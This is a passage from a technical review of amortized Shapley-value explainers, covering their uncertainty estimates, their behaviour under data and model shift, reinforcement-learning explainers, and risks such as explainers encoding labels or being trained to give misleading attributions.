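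This pattern arises partly because predictions far from the average have larger Shapley values, so the same relative error produces a larger absolute one. Most methods still identified the most influential features in the individual cases that Olsen examined. Distance from the average therefore matters less to people who only need those features than to people who use the exact values in further calculations.

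Sampling cannot remove errors in the value function, because a sampler converges to the Shapley values of whatever value function it uses. A fixed baseline avoids the problem because it does not require estimating how the features are related. With hidden features set to 0, permutation sampling has the same variance for the toy input whether that input is common or new.

### Prediction intervals for attributions

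*Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression* (Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues, 2023) puts an interval around each predicted attribution instead of sorting explanations. For each feature, conformal prediction sets the interval's width using the errors between predicted and reference attributions on a held-out calibration set. With 99 calibration inputs and a target of 95%, it takes the 95th smallest error and extends the interval that far on either side of each new prediction. If new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, the interval contains the reference value at least 95% of the time.

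This guarantee is an average over inputs, so it can hold even if every interval misses for a group that makes up 4% of the data. It also applies to each feature separately. In an explanation with twelve features, all twelve intervals are correct only 54% of the time if the misses are independent, and possibly as little as 40% of the time if they are not.

Alkhatib and colleagues explained tree ensembles on 30 datasets, using TreeSHAP for the reference values. They predicted the attributions with either a separate tree ensemble for each feature or one neural network for all features. The network more closely matches an amortized explainer as defined here. The table gives average widths on five datasets as a fraction of each attribution's range, so a width of 1 equals the whole range.

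| Dataset | Separate tree models, all features | One network, all features | One network, top ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.103 | 0.181 | 0.203 |
| Delta Ailerons | 0.066 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Churn | 0.100 | 25.484 | 0.197 |
| MC1 | 0.026 | 5.116 | 0.142 |
| PC2 | 0.012 | 5.475 | 0.295 |

On Churn, the network's intervals were on average 25 times as wide as the range they were supposed to narrow down. The cause is probably features whose attributions barely vary, because even a small error is large compared with a tiny range. For the ten most important features, the average width fell to a fifth of the range. (The Delta Ailerons data have only five features, so restricting them to the top ten changes nothing.)

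The basic method gives every input an interval of the same width, so its widths can't be used to identify risky explanations. Alkhatib and colleagues therefore tried scaling the intervals by estimates of each input's difficulty, based on its distance from the training data of each class, the classifier's confidence, or its distance to the nearest training examples. None of these significantly changed the average width across the datasets, but on the Abalone dataset, scaling the tree models' intervals by distance from the nearest class increased the average width from 0.094 to 0.219.

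This result and Olsen's finding that errors grow with distance may both hold, because the studies measured different things. Olsen measured errors from estimating the value function, while Alkhatib and colleagues measured how well a model could reproduce TreeSHAP's output. Average interval width is also a poor test of a warning signal, because useful intervals might be narrower for easy inputs and wider for hard ones, leaving the average unchanged. A more direct test would check whether inputs with wide intervals have larger errors.

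A later paper, *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction* (Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson, 2024), replaces separate guarantees for each feature with one for the whole explanation. The method predicts how similar an approximate explanation is to the true Shapley values and puts a conformal interval around that similarity. A user could then reject any explanation whose interval includes unacceptably low similarity. They report tight intervals on 20 public datasets. The guarantee is still an average over inputs, so it does not ensure the same reliability for rare cases.

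*CXPlain* (2019) uses an ensemble instead of a calibration set. It repeatedly resamples the training set with replacement and trains an explainer on each sample. The median of their attributions becomes the explanation, and the spread gives an interval. The same procedure would work for an amortized Shapley explainer.

Changing the training data can reveal errors that changing only the random seed would miss. Each new training set leaves out any particular example about 37% of the time. If an explanation depends on a single misleading example, about seven of 20 explainers would be trained without it and might give a different answer. Yang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their explainers agreed much less when trained on different subsets of the data than when trained with different seeds. But training on subsets also gave each explainer much less data, which may account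 for some of the disagreement. The ensemble's interval is not guaranteed to contain the correct value at any particular rate, and it misses errors that all the explainers share, such as those caused by biased labels.

### The efficiency gap

The efficiency gap is the simplest warning signal. A large gap proves that an explanation is wrong, but an explanation with no gap can still be wrong. For example, the explanation (0.9, 0.1, 1) has the same sum as the correct values (0.5, 0.5, 1), yet it gives feature 1 nine times the credit of feature 2, although the two are equally important.

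The gap detects only errors that do not cancel. For a gap $g$ and errors $e_i = \hat\phi_i - \phi_i$ with average $\bar e$, the squared error divides into two parts:

$$\sum_i e_i^2 = \frac{g^2}{d} + \sum_i (e_i - \bar e)^2.$$

The first part gives a minimum for the squared error. An explanation of (0.6, 0.3, 0.8) has a gap of 0.3, so its squared error is at least 0.03; it is actually 0.09. If errors are equally large on average and unrelated across features, this minimum is on average $1/d$ of the squared error. That is a third for the toy model and about half a percent for an image with 196 patches.

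Additive efficient normalization removes the gap, so the gap can no longer flag bad explanations. The gap before normalization is also unreliable if the network was trained with normalization, because adding the same amount to every raw output then leaves the training loss unchanged. Training therefore doesn't push the raw outputs toward the correct sum, and the gap can be large even when the final explanation is perfectly accurate.

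Explanations can be inaccurate even when there is no gap. The fast time-series explainer in *GRAIL* always produces attributions with exactly the right sum, but its explanations became less faithful to the model on synthetic data with a weak signal, as measured by replacing parts of the series with realistic values.

*XAInomaly* (2025) uses a related check for an explainer of anomalies in mobile-network traffic. Its "confidence score" is the average absolute difference between the actual change in the model's output and the explainer's approximation of that change, so a higher score means less reason for confidence. Because the score is an average over many samples, it can be low even when a few explanations are bad.

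A more thorough check compares the attributions with the model's output on several feature subsets, not just the full one, but correct Shapley values also fail to match those outputs when features interact. On the toy model, the exact values have a weighted squared mismatch of 0.33 under KernelSHAP's weights, compared with 0.55 for (0.9, 0.1, 1). The wrong explanation (0, 1, 1) for the additive model $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + x_3$ also has a mismatch of 0.33. A user who doesn't know how strongly the features interact therefore cannot tell from the mismatch whether the explanation is wrong.

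### Error bounds for a single input

Recent work on uncertainty in explanations has mostly addressed related problems. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) constructs input-dependent intervals for the contributions of whole data sources, such as images and text, rather than for the output of an amortized explainer. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) uses conformal prediction to control how faithful an image explanation is to the classifier. It does this without reference explanations, so its guarantee does not limit how far an explanation can be from the true Shapley values.

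*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), a method for deciding which pieces of context to keep, does give an error bound for individual Shapley values, but for sampled estimates. Suppose every contribution lies between $-B$ and $B$, and a trained value function is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ on any subset. With $M$ samples and $d$ features, the error of every attribution is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d/\delta)}{M}} + 2\varepsilon$$

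with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as $M$ grows. The second comes from the value function and does not shrink, which is the limitation that Olsen's results illustrate.

In the toy model, feature 3 leads the others by 0.5. With $B = 1$ and no error in the value function, the bound requires 154 orderings to guarantee with 95% probability that feature 3 ranks first. The bound requires about 3,830 orderings if the value function can be wrong by 0.1, and no number is enough if it can be wrong by 0.125 or more.

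An amortized explainer has no equivalent of $M$ that a user could increase for a difficult input. Its forward pass also never runs the explained model with features hidden, so it cannot detect when the model handles a combination of features unusually. A user can check an explanation by sampling. With 100 orderings and an exact value function, the bound is 0.31 for each toy attribution, so this check would usually reveal the error of 0.4 in (0.9, 0.1, 1). But those orderings already give a sampled estimate with an expected squared error of 0.005, so the user would no longer need the explainer for that input.

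## What happens when the data or the explained model changes?

An amortized explainer can become inaccurate when it receives inputs unlike its training data, or when someone retrains the model it explains. The proof that training can produce exact Shapley values applies only to new inputs from the training distribution and to the original model. Few researchers have measured how much accuracy an explainer loses in either case.

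### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem of Jethani and colleagues has this limit because the training loss is an average over the training distribution, so inputs that never occur in that distribution don't affect the loss. Two explainers that agree on every possible training input therefore have the same loss, however much they disagree on other inputs.

Suppose the features of the toy model, $x_1x_2 + x_3$, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, with hidden features set to 0. The exact Shapley values are $x_1x_2/2$ for each of features 1 and 2, and $x_3$ for feature 3. A linear explainer can't represent the product, and its best fit on this distribution is $(x_1+x_2)/4 - 1/8$ for each of features 1 and 2. The root-mean-square error for each is about 0.04, and the error never exceeds 0.125.

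At the input (3, 3, 1), the same explainer gives (1.375, 1.375, 1), but the exact values are (4.5, 4.5, 1). The error on each of features 1 and 2 is 3.125, which is 25 times the largest error in the training range.

Additive efficient normalization makes the attributions sum to the model's output, but it doesn't improve every attribution. The attributions sum to 3.75 and the model's output is 10, so the correction adds a third of the 6.25 gap to each and gives about (3.46, 3.46, 3.08). The total squared error falls from 19.5 to 6.5. But the attribution for feature 3, which was exactly right, is now about three times its correct value, and the three features look almost equally important.

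Explanations of shifted inputs can still be accurate. The linear explainer explains feature 3 correctly at any value, and an explainer that had learned the rule $x_1x_2/2$ would also explain the other two features correctly. Accuracy outside the training range depends on how the network extrapolates, which the training data don't determine.

A shift can also make some inputs more common without leaving the training range. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between 0.9 and 1 for all new inputs, the linear explainer's root-mean-square error on features 1 and 2 rises from 0.04 to 0.10. Such inputs made up 1% of the training distribution, so they are now 100 times as common. If no kind of input becomes more than $K$ times as common, the average squared error can grow by at most a factor of $K$. Here the squared error grows about sixfold, below the limit of 100.

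### Does a sampler adapt?

A sampler computes each explanation from scratch by querying the current model. At (3, 3, 1), the ordering 1, 2, 3 gives (0, 9, 1) and its reverse gives (9, 0, 1), so their average is exact. Without this pairing, $m$ orderings have an expected squared error of $40.5/m$, so seven orderings, or 28 model calls, are enough to beat the normalized linear explainer. The sampler's error is larger at (3, 3, 1) than at (1, 1, 1), but only in proportion to the attributions of features 1 and 2.

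This advantage can disappear if the value function uses a surrogate. If the surrogate was trained to imitate last month's model and the model has since been updated, a sampler that queries only the surrogate will still converge to the old model's Shapley values. The surrogate may also be inaccurate on inputs from a new population, even if the original model hasn't changed.

For a given model and input, the correct Shapley values can change with the data if hidden features take values drawn independently from the population, but not if they are set to a fixed baseline such as 0. With population draws, the toy model's Shapley values at (1, 1, 1) are (0.375, 0.375, 0.5) when every feature averages 0.5. If the population changes so that every feature averages 1, all three values become zero. An explainer trained on the old population would still give the old values, which correctly describe how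 the input differs from that population. Anyone testing the explainer therefore has to decide which population the explanation should refer to.

### Tests on different data

In the image experiments on stochastic amortization, the explainer did well on "external" data. These data were 1,963 held-out photographs from Imagenette, the ten-class dataset that also supplied the training images. The result shows that the explainer works on new photographs from the same classes, but it isn't evidence about photographs from another source.

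Yang and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier and its text explainer on Yelp reviews, then applied both to SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. On SST-2, the explainer's attributions had a rank correlation of about 0.50 with estimates from 25 orderings, compared with 0.61 on Yelp. KernelSHAP with 100 subsets reached 0.46 on SST-2 and took 1.6 seconds per text, while the explainer took 0.017 seconds.

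The explainer's score fell from 0.61 to 0.50, but its advantage over sampling shrank much more. On Yelp, it was more accurate than KernelSHAP with 2,000 subsets. On SST-2, it only narrowly beat KernelSHAP with 100 subsets, and Yang and colleagues report, without giving the figure, that KernelSHAP with 200 did slightly better. Some of this change probably comes from SST-2's shorter texts, which are easier to sample, but the test can't separate that effect from the effect of unfamiliar data.

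The shift was also fairly mild, because both datasets label texts as positive or negative, and words such as "great" and "terrible" matter in both restaurant and film reviews. Yang and colleagues suggest that one explainer might serve several domains, but they advise against explaining predictions on out-of-domain data without verification.

A second, indirect test used explanations to help adapt a classifier trained on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. Accuracy was 68.0% with amortized explanations and 67.4% with KernelSHAP explanations based on 2,000 subsets. But it was already 67.3% when every token received the same score, so the task barely depended on the explanations and is a weak test of their accuracy.

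*OperatorSHAP* handles a different kind of change, in the number of features. Its inputs are physical quantities measured on a grid. A finer grid has more points to explain, so an explainer with a fixed number of outputs can't handle it. *OperatorSHAP* predicts credit per unit of area, which can be added up over a region to get that region's credit at any grid spacing. On a heat-flow problem, one trained explainer produced attributions on both an 8-by-8 and a 16-by-16 grid, with results comparable to those of the regression-adjusted sampler of Witter and colleagues. This shows that an explainer can transfer between resolutions, but not that it works under unfamiliar physical conditions.

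A more informative design would increase the shift gradually and measure the error at each step. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) does this for another type of explainer, which describes a network's internal activity using a learned dictionary of patterns. The experiment rotated and rescaled the covariance of a small network's inputs, which describes how the features vary and correlate. As the shift grew, the fixed explainer became steadily less faithful to the network, while a version that adapted to the new data stayed nearly as faithful as before. Shapley values measure something different, so the size of this loss doesn't apply to amortized Shapley explainers, but the same design would work for testing them. Tests on corrupted inputs, such as blurred photographs or misspelled reviews, also seem to be missing.

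### When the explained model is retrained

An amortized explainer usually receives only the input, so its attributions stay the same when the model changes. Suppose retraining turns the toy model into $x_1 + x_3$. The output at (1, 1, 1) is still 2, but the Shapley values are now (1, 0, 1). The old explainer still outputs (0.5, 0.5, 1), which assigns 0.5 to $x_2$, a feature the new model doesn't use. These attributions sum to 2, so the efficiency gap is zero and normalization doesn't change them. Adding the model's prediction to the explainer's inputs, as FF-SHAP does, wouldn't help here because the prediction hasn't changed.

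*Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (2022) shows that an explanation can lose its validity after a single model update. Its example is a logistic regression model trained step by step on artificial data with two features. As the relationship between the features and the label changed, the model's decision boundary moved and its Shapley values changed drastically. The paper also notes that updates often alter only part of a model, so many old explanations may remain correct. With an amortized explainer, it is difficult to know which explanations are still correct.

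Sampling can answer that question on a small test set. In the example above, the new model is additive, so one ordering gives exactly (1, 0, 1) and reveals the error in four model calls. Models with interactions need more orderings. The two-reference correction for sampling noise then gives the average squared error over the test inputs. Running this check after every update takes far fewer model calls than relabelling the whole training set, but it could miss a change that affects only rare inputs.

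If the explainer fails the check, it needs more training. Covert and colleagues found that their image explainers performed better when training started from an existing model rather than from scratch. This suggests that the old explainer's weights could be a useful starting point after a small update.

Many networks compute a set of intermediate numbers from the input and combine them in a linear final layer. A common kind of update changes only this final layer, and it may not require retraining the explainer. An explainer for the intermediate numbers remains valid because Shapley values are additive. Suppose the toy model's intermediate numbers are $x_1x_2$ and $x_3$. At (1, 1, 1), their Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the final layer changes from $x_1x_2 + x_3$ to $2x_1x_2 + 3x_3$, the new Shapley values are $2 \times (0.5, 0.5, 0) + 3 \times (0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 3)$.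 The drawback is that the explainer must predict an attribution for each pair of input feature and intermediate number, or about 150,000 attributions for an image with 196 patches and a model with 768 intermediate numbers. The method also applies only to the model's raw scores, since converting them to probabilities is not linear.

*TVE* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) uses a related idea for image classifiers. For each patch, its explainer predicts the intermediate numbers that the classifier would compute from the patch and its neighbours alone, and those it would compute from the rest of the image. The classifier's current final layers convert both sets into log-probabilities, and the difference is the patch's score. The explainer therefore needs no further training to explain a new classifier built on the same underlying network. However, the scores aren't Shapley values, because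 each depends on only two subsets of patches instead of every subset.

Wang and colleagues pre-trained TVE on ImageNet and applied it, without further training, to classifiers for Imagenette, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of cats and dogs. They report that its fidelity, meaning how closely its scores reflect the classifier's behaviour, was competitive with leading methods. However, Imagenette is a subset of ImageNet, so TVE had already been trained on similar photographs. The result also doesn't show whether an amortized Shapley explainer would transfer equally well.

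### Explaining an agent that keeps learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, where a state is the set of features the agent observes. When the policy changes, the states the agent visits also change, so an explainer has to handle a new model and new data together. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, an amortized explainer for this setting.

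FastSVERL can explain the probability of an action, the total reward the agent can expect from a state, or a prediction of that reward. To explain an action, its value function averages the action's probability over all visited states that match the known features. Changing the policy therefore also changes the value function. A surrogate learns these averages, and the explainer learns from the surrogate using FastSHAP's loss and additive efficient normalization.

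Beechey and Şimşek prove that an ideal explainer gives exact Shapley values in every state that the current policy visits with positive probability. In one of their test environments, a small grid with a missing cell, an agent that follows the best policy from either starting cell never enters cell (1, 3), so the theorem puts no limit on how wrong the explanation there can be. This matters to someone who wants to know what the agent would do if it were pushed off its usual route.

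The main accuracy tests used a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with two-letter codes and two guesses. This version has eight features and only 53 states, which is small enough to compute exact Shapley values. For explanations of expected reward, the explainer's mean squared error fell below 0.01, which means a typical error of less than 0.1 per feature in a game where total reward ranges from −2 to 1. Explainers trained on the surrogate's values were less accurate than those trained on exact values.

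The largest version of the game has 36 features and at least $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ states, far too many to compute exact Shapley values. Training still converged, in about as many updates as in the versions with 24 and 30 features. Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that convergence doesn't show that the explanations were accurate. They suggest that a loss near zero would at least show that the explainer had learned the surrogate's Shapley values. But when features interact, even exact Shapley values leave a positive loss, so the final loss doesn't show how much is due to interaction and how much to error. The final loss for expected reward was 0.16, 0.63 and 0.76 in the three largest games.

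In one state of the largest game, the explainer gave almost no credit to guess slots that the agent hadn't used. Beechey and Şimşek take this as a sign that the explainer correctly ignores irrelevant features. This is weak evidence, because an empty slot shows how far the game has progressed, so its exact Shapley value may not be zero.

#### Learning from old data

Collecting new experience can be expensive, so Beechey and Şimşek also tried training on states that the agent had visited under earlier policies. They weighted each stored state by

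$$\frac{\pi(s,a)}{\pi_t(s,a)},$$

where $a$ is the action that the agent took in state $s$, $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_t$ is the policy at the time. The aim of this technique, called importance sampling, is to make the old data resemble data from the current policy.

In the small Mastermind game, a surrogate trained on weighted old data was more accurate than one trained on unweighted old data, but less accurate than one trained on data from the current policy. These experiments measured errors in the surrogate, not in the Shapley values. Weighting cannot supply states that are missing from the old data.

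The weights may also not work as intended. Suppose the old policy chose action A 30% of the time in some state and action B 70% of the time, while the new policy chooses them 90% and 10% of the time. The weights are 3 for A and 1/7 for B, and their average over the old policy's choices is $0.3 \times 3 + 0.7 \times 1/7 = 1$. The average is 1 in every state, as long as the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one takes. So on average the weights don't change how much each state counts, even if the new policy visits it far more often. A proper correction would use the ratio of the state's frequencies under the two policies, but that ratio is unknown.

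This could explain why, in the grid environment, the surrogate was less accurate with the raw weights than with no weights. The raw weights add noise without shifting the average. Dividing the weights by their sum in each training batch gave the best results of any method that used old data. This step limits the influence of rare, very large weights, so states where the policies disagree tend to count for less.

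#### Keeping up with the agent

In the most direct test with a changing model, Beechey and Şimşek trained the agent, the surrogate and the explainer together. They varied the number of explainer updates per policy update from 1 to 50 and compared the explanations with exact Shapley values throughout training. The error was low at first, but only because an untrained agent barely responds to its features and an untrained explainer outputs values near zero.

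The explainer's error rose sharply as the agent's performance improved when the explainer received one or two updates per policy update, which suggests that it was still explaining an earlier policy. The error stayed relatively low with 10 or 50 updates. The extra updates made little difference to explanations of actions in the grid environment, where errors were already small.

These results suggest that an explainer can follow a model that changes gradually, if it trains fast enough. A company that replaces its model once a month makes a larger change each time, and its explainer would need to train on the new model before anyone relied on it. The experiments didn't include a sampler run on the current policy, so they don't show whether continuous training uses computation better than sampling does.

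Beechey and Şimşek also found a way to do without the surrogate, one of the components that can become outdated. They drew a single visited state that matched the known features and used the agent's action probability there as the training target. One draw is noisy, but the explainer averages out the noise, as it does with noisy Shapley labels. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of training on exact values. The method needs matching states from the current policy, which are easy to find among the game's 53 states. With continuous features, the only exact match is often the state being explained, so the estimate treats the hidden features as known.

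## Does it matter that the explainer is itself an unexplained model?

The explainer's opacity matters mainly when nobody can check its output. The explainer estimates Shapley values, which have an exact definition, so a user can measure its errors without knowing how the network produces its estimates.

### One opaque model vouching for another

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) is the best-known argument against explaining models that people can't follow. An explanation that matched a model on every input would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If people can't tell which ones, they can't fully trust the explanation or the model. Rudin recommends using a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules, and argues that this often sacrifices little accuracy. An amortized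 explainer looks like an especially bad case because it adds a second unreadable model to the first.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that allowing only readable models is often a severe limitation, though they accept that a readable model is preferable when it is equally accurate. Treating the model as a black box lets people choose the model and the form of explanation separately.

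Rudin's point about imperfect copies applies less to a Shapley explainer, which isn't meant to copy the model. It outputs one number per feature, and the value function determines the correct numbers. For the toy model, the output (0.45, 0.55, 1) has a squared error of 0.005, and explaining how the explainer's weights produced that output wouldn't change the error.

Her point about not knowing where the errors are does apply to amortized explainers. A low average error on test inputs doesn't show which new explanations are wrong, and warning signals only rank explanations by their risk of error.

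### Which guarantees are lost?

Permutation sampling provides a standard error, calculated from how much a feature's contribution varies across the sampled orderings, and sampling more orderings reduces it. An amortized explainer provides no equivalent error estimate, because running it again gives the same answer.

The network's output can also lack properties that make Shapley values attractive. Features that contribute equally should get equal credit, but (0.45, 0.55, 1) gives feature 2 more than feature 1. A feature that never affects the value function should get zero, but a network may give it some credit. Additive efficient normalization restores only the correct sum, and it can give credit to a feature that had correctly received none. Suppose the toy model has a fourth feature that it ignores, and the explainer outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0). The correction adds 0.075 to every attribution,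 including the fourth feature's.

Sampled estimates don't have all these properties either. A single ordering gives (0, 1, 1), so two equal features get very different attributions, and KernelSHAP with few subsets can give credit to an ignored feature. But permutation sampling always gives an ignored feature exactly zero, because revealing that feature never changes the output. A nonzero attribution from permutation sampling therefore proves that the value function depends on the feature, which is useful to someone who wants to know whether a lender's model uses postcodes. A small nonzero attribution from a trained explainer doesn't prove that dependence.

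### Can an explainer hide the prediction in its explanation?

Some learned explainers have produced explanations that did little more than encode the answer. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied explainers that select features instead of scoring them. A selector network takes the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor network predicts the label from those features alone. In L2X and INVASE, the two networks train together, and the selector's training score improves when the predictor is right.

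This lets the selector pass the label to the predictor through its choice of pixels. It can classify a handwritten digit, then reveal one particular pixel for every 3, another for every 4, and so on. The predictor learns which digit each position stands for and ignores the pixel's brightness. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of revealed features reveals at most one.

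They tested this on the MNIST handwritten digits. To detect the code, they trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with randomly hidden pixels. It never saw the selector's choices in training, so it couldn't learn what the positions of the selected pixels meant. They also built REAL-X, which trains its predictor on random masks for the same reason, and BASE-X, a jointly trained version of REAL-X, as a control.

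| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X revealed a single pixel per image. EVAL-X's 11.4% accuracy may be slightly too low, because it almost never trained on images with so little visible, like the evaluation model in the FastSHAP image tests. But one pixel of a digit can't support 96% accuracy without a code. Retraining the evaluator on the selector's choices would not have exposed the problem, because the evaluator could have learned the code too.

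The same thing happened on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart. L2X was 75.0% accurate with its own predictor and 54.0% accurate with EVAL-X. The two answers were about equally common, so chance accuracy was about 50%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

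Joint training can also lead the selector to omit a feature that determines which rule applies. In one artificial dataset, the sign of feature 11 determined whether the label depended on features 1 and 2 or on features 3 to 6. A selector can reveal the relevant group and leave out feature 11, because the predictor can infer the sign from which group was selected. INVASE selected feature 11 in 41% of cases and L2X in 24%, while REAL-X always selected it.

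#### Does this apply to a Shapley explainer?

*Have We Learned to Explain?* warns that the problem extends beyond selecting features. A network that outputs the coefficients of a linear model for each input could encode the answer in those coefficients. An amortized Shapley explainer looks similar because it outputs numbers that add up to the prediction.

The fixed value function prevents the cheating. FastSHAP trains its surrogate first, on subsets drawn without regard to the explainer, and doesn't change it while the explainer trains. The surrogate therefore can't learn a code from the explainer, and any departure from the Shapley values raises the explainer's expected loss. Feature 11 would also get credit wherever revealing it changes the value function's output.

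People can still read the prediction from a Shapley explanation by adding up the attributions, but this is harmless because efficiency requires it. The protection would disappear if someone trained the surrogate and the explainer together and rewarded both for agreeing. It also doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. A network trained on too little data might recognize the class and output attributions typical of that class. These would be inaccurate, but their loss wouldn't be deceptively low, and comparing them with reference values would expose the error.

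### How exact Shapley values can leak the label

A Shapley explanation can exaggerate a classifier's confidence even when all its values are correct. A classifier has separate Shapley values for each class, so someone has to choose which class to explain. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that this choice can leak information about the label.

Suppose a hospital's model uses two facts, A and B, to predict whether a patient will be readmitted. It gives readmission a probability of 50% with neither fact, 80% with only A, 30% with only B and 55% with both. The exact Shapley values for readmission are 0.275 for A and −0.225 for B. If the patient was readmitted and an analyst explains that class, A ranks first, and A alone gives readmission a probability of 80%. If the patient was not readmitted and the analyst explains the opposite class, B ranks first, and B alone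 gives that class a probability of 70%. In both cases, the top feature alone makes the outcome look more predictable than it was, because with both facts the model gives readmission only 55% and no readmission only 45%.

Explaining the predicted class instead stops the true label from leaking on average. It can still make the prediction look too certain. Here, a reader who sees only A infers 80% rather than 55%.

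*Don't be fooled* tests this on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. On all three datasets, when analysts explained the true label, the few top features from many common methods gave better predictions than the whole input. FastSHAP and ordinary SHAP are both vulnerable, so amortization isn't the cause.

The proposed remedy is a different value function, which scores a subset by how closely the model's probabilities on that subset match its probabilities on the full input:

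$$v(S) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x_S)\bigr).$$

Here $x_S$ contains only the features in $S$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the hospital example, A gets about −0.01 and B about 0.015. Both values are close to zero because either fact alone is misleading. However, the signs no longer show which fact pushes toward readmission.

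FastSHAP-KL is an amortized explainer for this value function. The researchers compared it with FastSHAP, which explained the predicted class, in an insertion test that recorded the probability an evaluation network assigned to the true class. Averaged on a logarithmic scale over all steps, that probability was 25% with FastSHAP-KL and 16% with FastSHAP on the retinal images, and 93% and 92% on the heart recordings. On the discharge notes, FastSHAP was slightly ahead. The test favours FastSHAP-KL's aim, because the ranking that scores best on this test is one that preserves the full set of probabilities.

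Explaining the same class for every input avoids the leak caused by choosing the class. Showing A's positive attribution with B's negative one also makes A's attribution harder to misread.

### Does borrowing from similar inputs hide unusual behaviour?

Some image explainers became more accurate than the noisy labels they were trained on because training averaged over similar inputs. That averaging could also hide the unusual behaviour an auditor is looking for, although this is an inference from how training works, not an experimental finding.

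Suppose a lender's model is $x_1x_2 + x_3$ for nearly everyone, but a rare fourth feature can stand in for feature 2:

$$f = x_1\max(x_2, x_4) + x_3.$$

Feature 4 might be membership in a club that one applicant in a thousand belongs to. With hidden features set to 0, the exact Shapley values for a member at (1, 1, 1, 1) are (2/3, 1/6, 1, 1/6). An explainer that ignores membership gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The efficiency gap is zero and the error adds less than 0.0002 to the average squared error, so the mistake would not show up in either figure.

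Permutation sampling would probably find the rule. Feature 4 gets credit whenever it comes after feature 1 and before feature 2, which happens in a sixth of orderings. Twenty orderings, which take 100 model calls, would give it some credit 97% of the time, and any credit would prove that the model uses it.

The explainer receives feature 4 as an input, so it can learn the rule instead of smoothing it away if its training data includes enough cases the rule applies to. An auditor who suspects such a rule could add more of these cases. That doesn't help with rules nobody has suspected, so an auditor looking for those should estimate some explanations by sampling the model directly instead of using the explainer. Researchers could measure the problem by planting rules of different rarity in a known model and recording how rare a rule must be before the explainer starts to miss it.

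### Could someone train the explainer to give harmless reasons?

Whoever trains an explainer controls its labels. The lender could take the correct attributions for a club member, move feature 4's credit to feature 2, and train on (2/3, 1/3, 1, 0). These values still have the correct sum, but they hide the role of membership. A more careful lender could do this only for members and use the correct attributions for everyone else, which would barely affect the average error. This possibility follows directly from how training works, but it is also an inference, because neither the FastSHAP experiments nor the encoding experiments tested an explainer deliberately trained to mislead.

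A dishonest owner can manipulate explanations even when they are computed by sampling from the model. *Don't be fooled* cites earlier work showing that unrealistic replacement values make explanation methods easier to attack. A model can be built to detect the artificial inputs that a sampler creates and produce harmless-looking outputs for them. An amortized explainer makes manipulation easier because the owner doesn't have to change the model itself.

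A checker who sees only predictions and explanations can verify little more than the sum of the attributions, which a rigged explainer can easily get right. To compute independent reference values, the checker needs to run the deployed model on inputs they choose, including ones with features replaced. They also need the exact value function, with any baseline or background data it uses. If the lender supplies a surrogate, the checker has to test it against the model too, since a rigged surrogate would make misleading explanations look accurate. They don't need the weights of either network.

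The checker should also choose the test inputs after the lender has fixed the explainer. Otherwise the lender could train it to be accurate on those inputs alone. Explanations already sent to customers are a good source, because the lender can't revise them. If 1% of explanations are dishonest, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. With 12 features and 100 orderings per explanation, checking all 300 takes 390,000 model calls. If the dishonesty affects only one small group, the checker has to sample from that group separately, and may not know which group it is.

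### A model that predicts through its own attributions

Another response to the objection is to stop using a separate explainer. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViaSHAP, a network that outputs an attribution for each feature and then adds them up to get its prediction. For a classifier, it does this for every class and can convert the totals into probabilities.

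Adding up to the prediction doesn't make the attributions meaningful. A network could predict 2 for the toy input and assign everything to feature 1, as (2, 0, 0). This is the kind of freedom that *Have We Learned to Explain?* warned about. ViaSHAP therefore adds a second term to its training loss:

$$\text{prediction loss} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\bigl(V(x_S) - V(0) - \textstyle\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

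Here $\phi_i(x)$ is the attribution for feature $i$, $V$ is the sum of the network's attributions, and $x_S$ is the input with the features outside $S$ set to a baseline. Each training step runs the network on the full input and on a masked copy, then compares the change in output from the baseline to the masked copy with the sum of the full input's attributions for the features in $S$. This is FastSHAP's loss, except that the attributions explain the same network that produces them. If the network gives the same outputs as the toy model on masked inputs, the second term averages 1.33 for (2, 0, 0) and 0.17 for the exact Shapley values.

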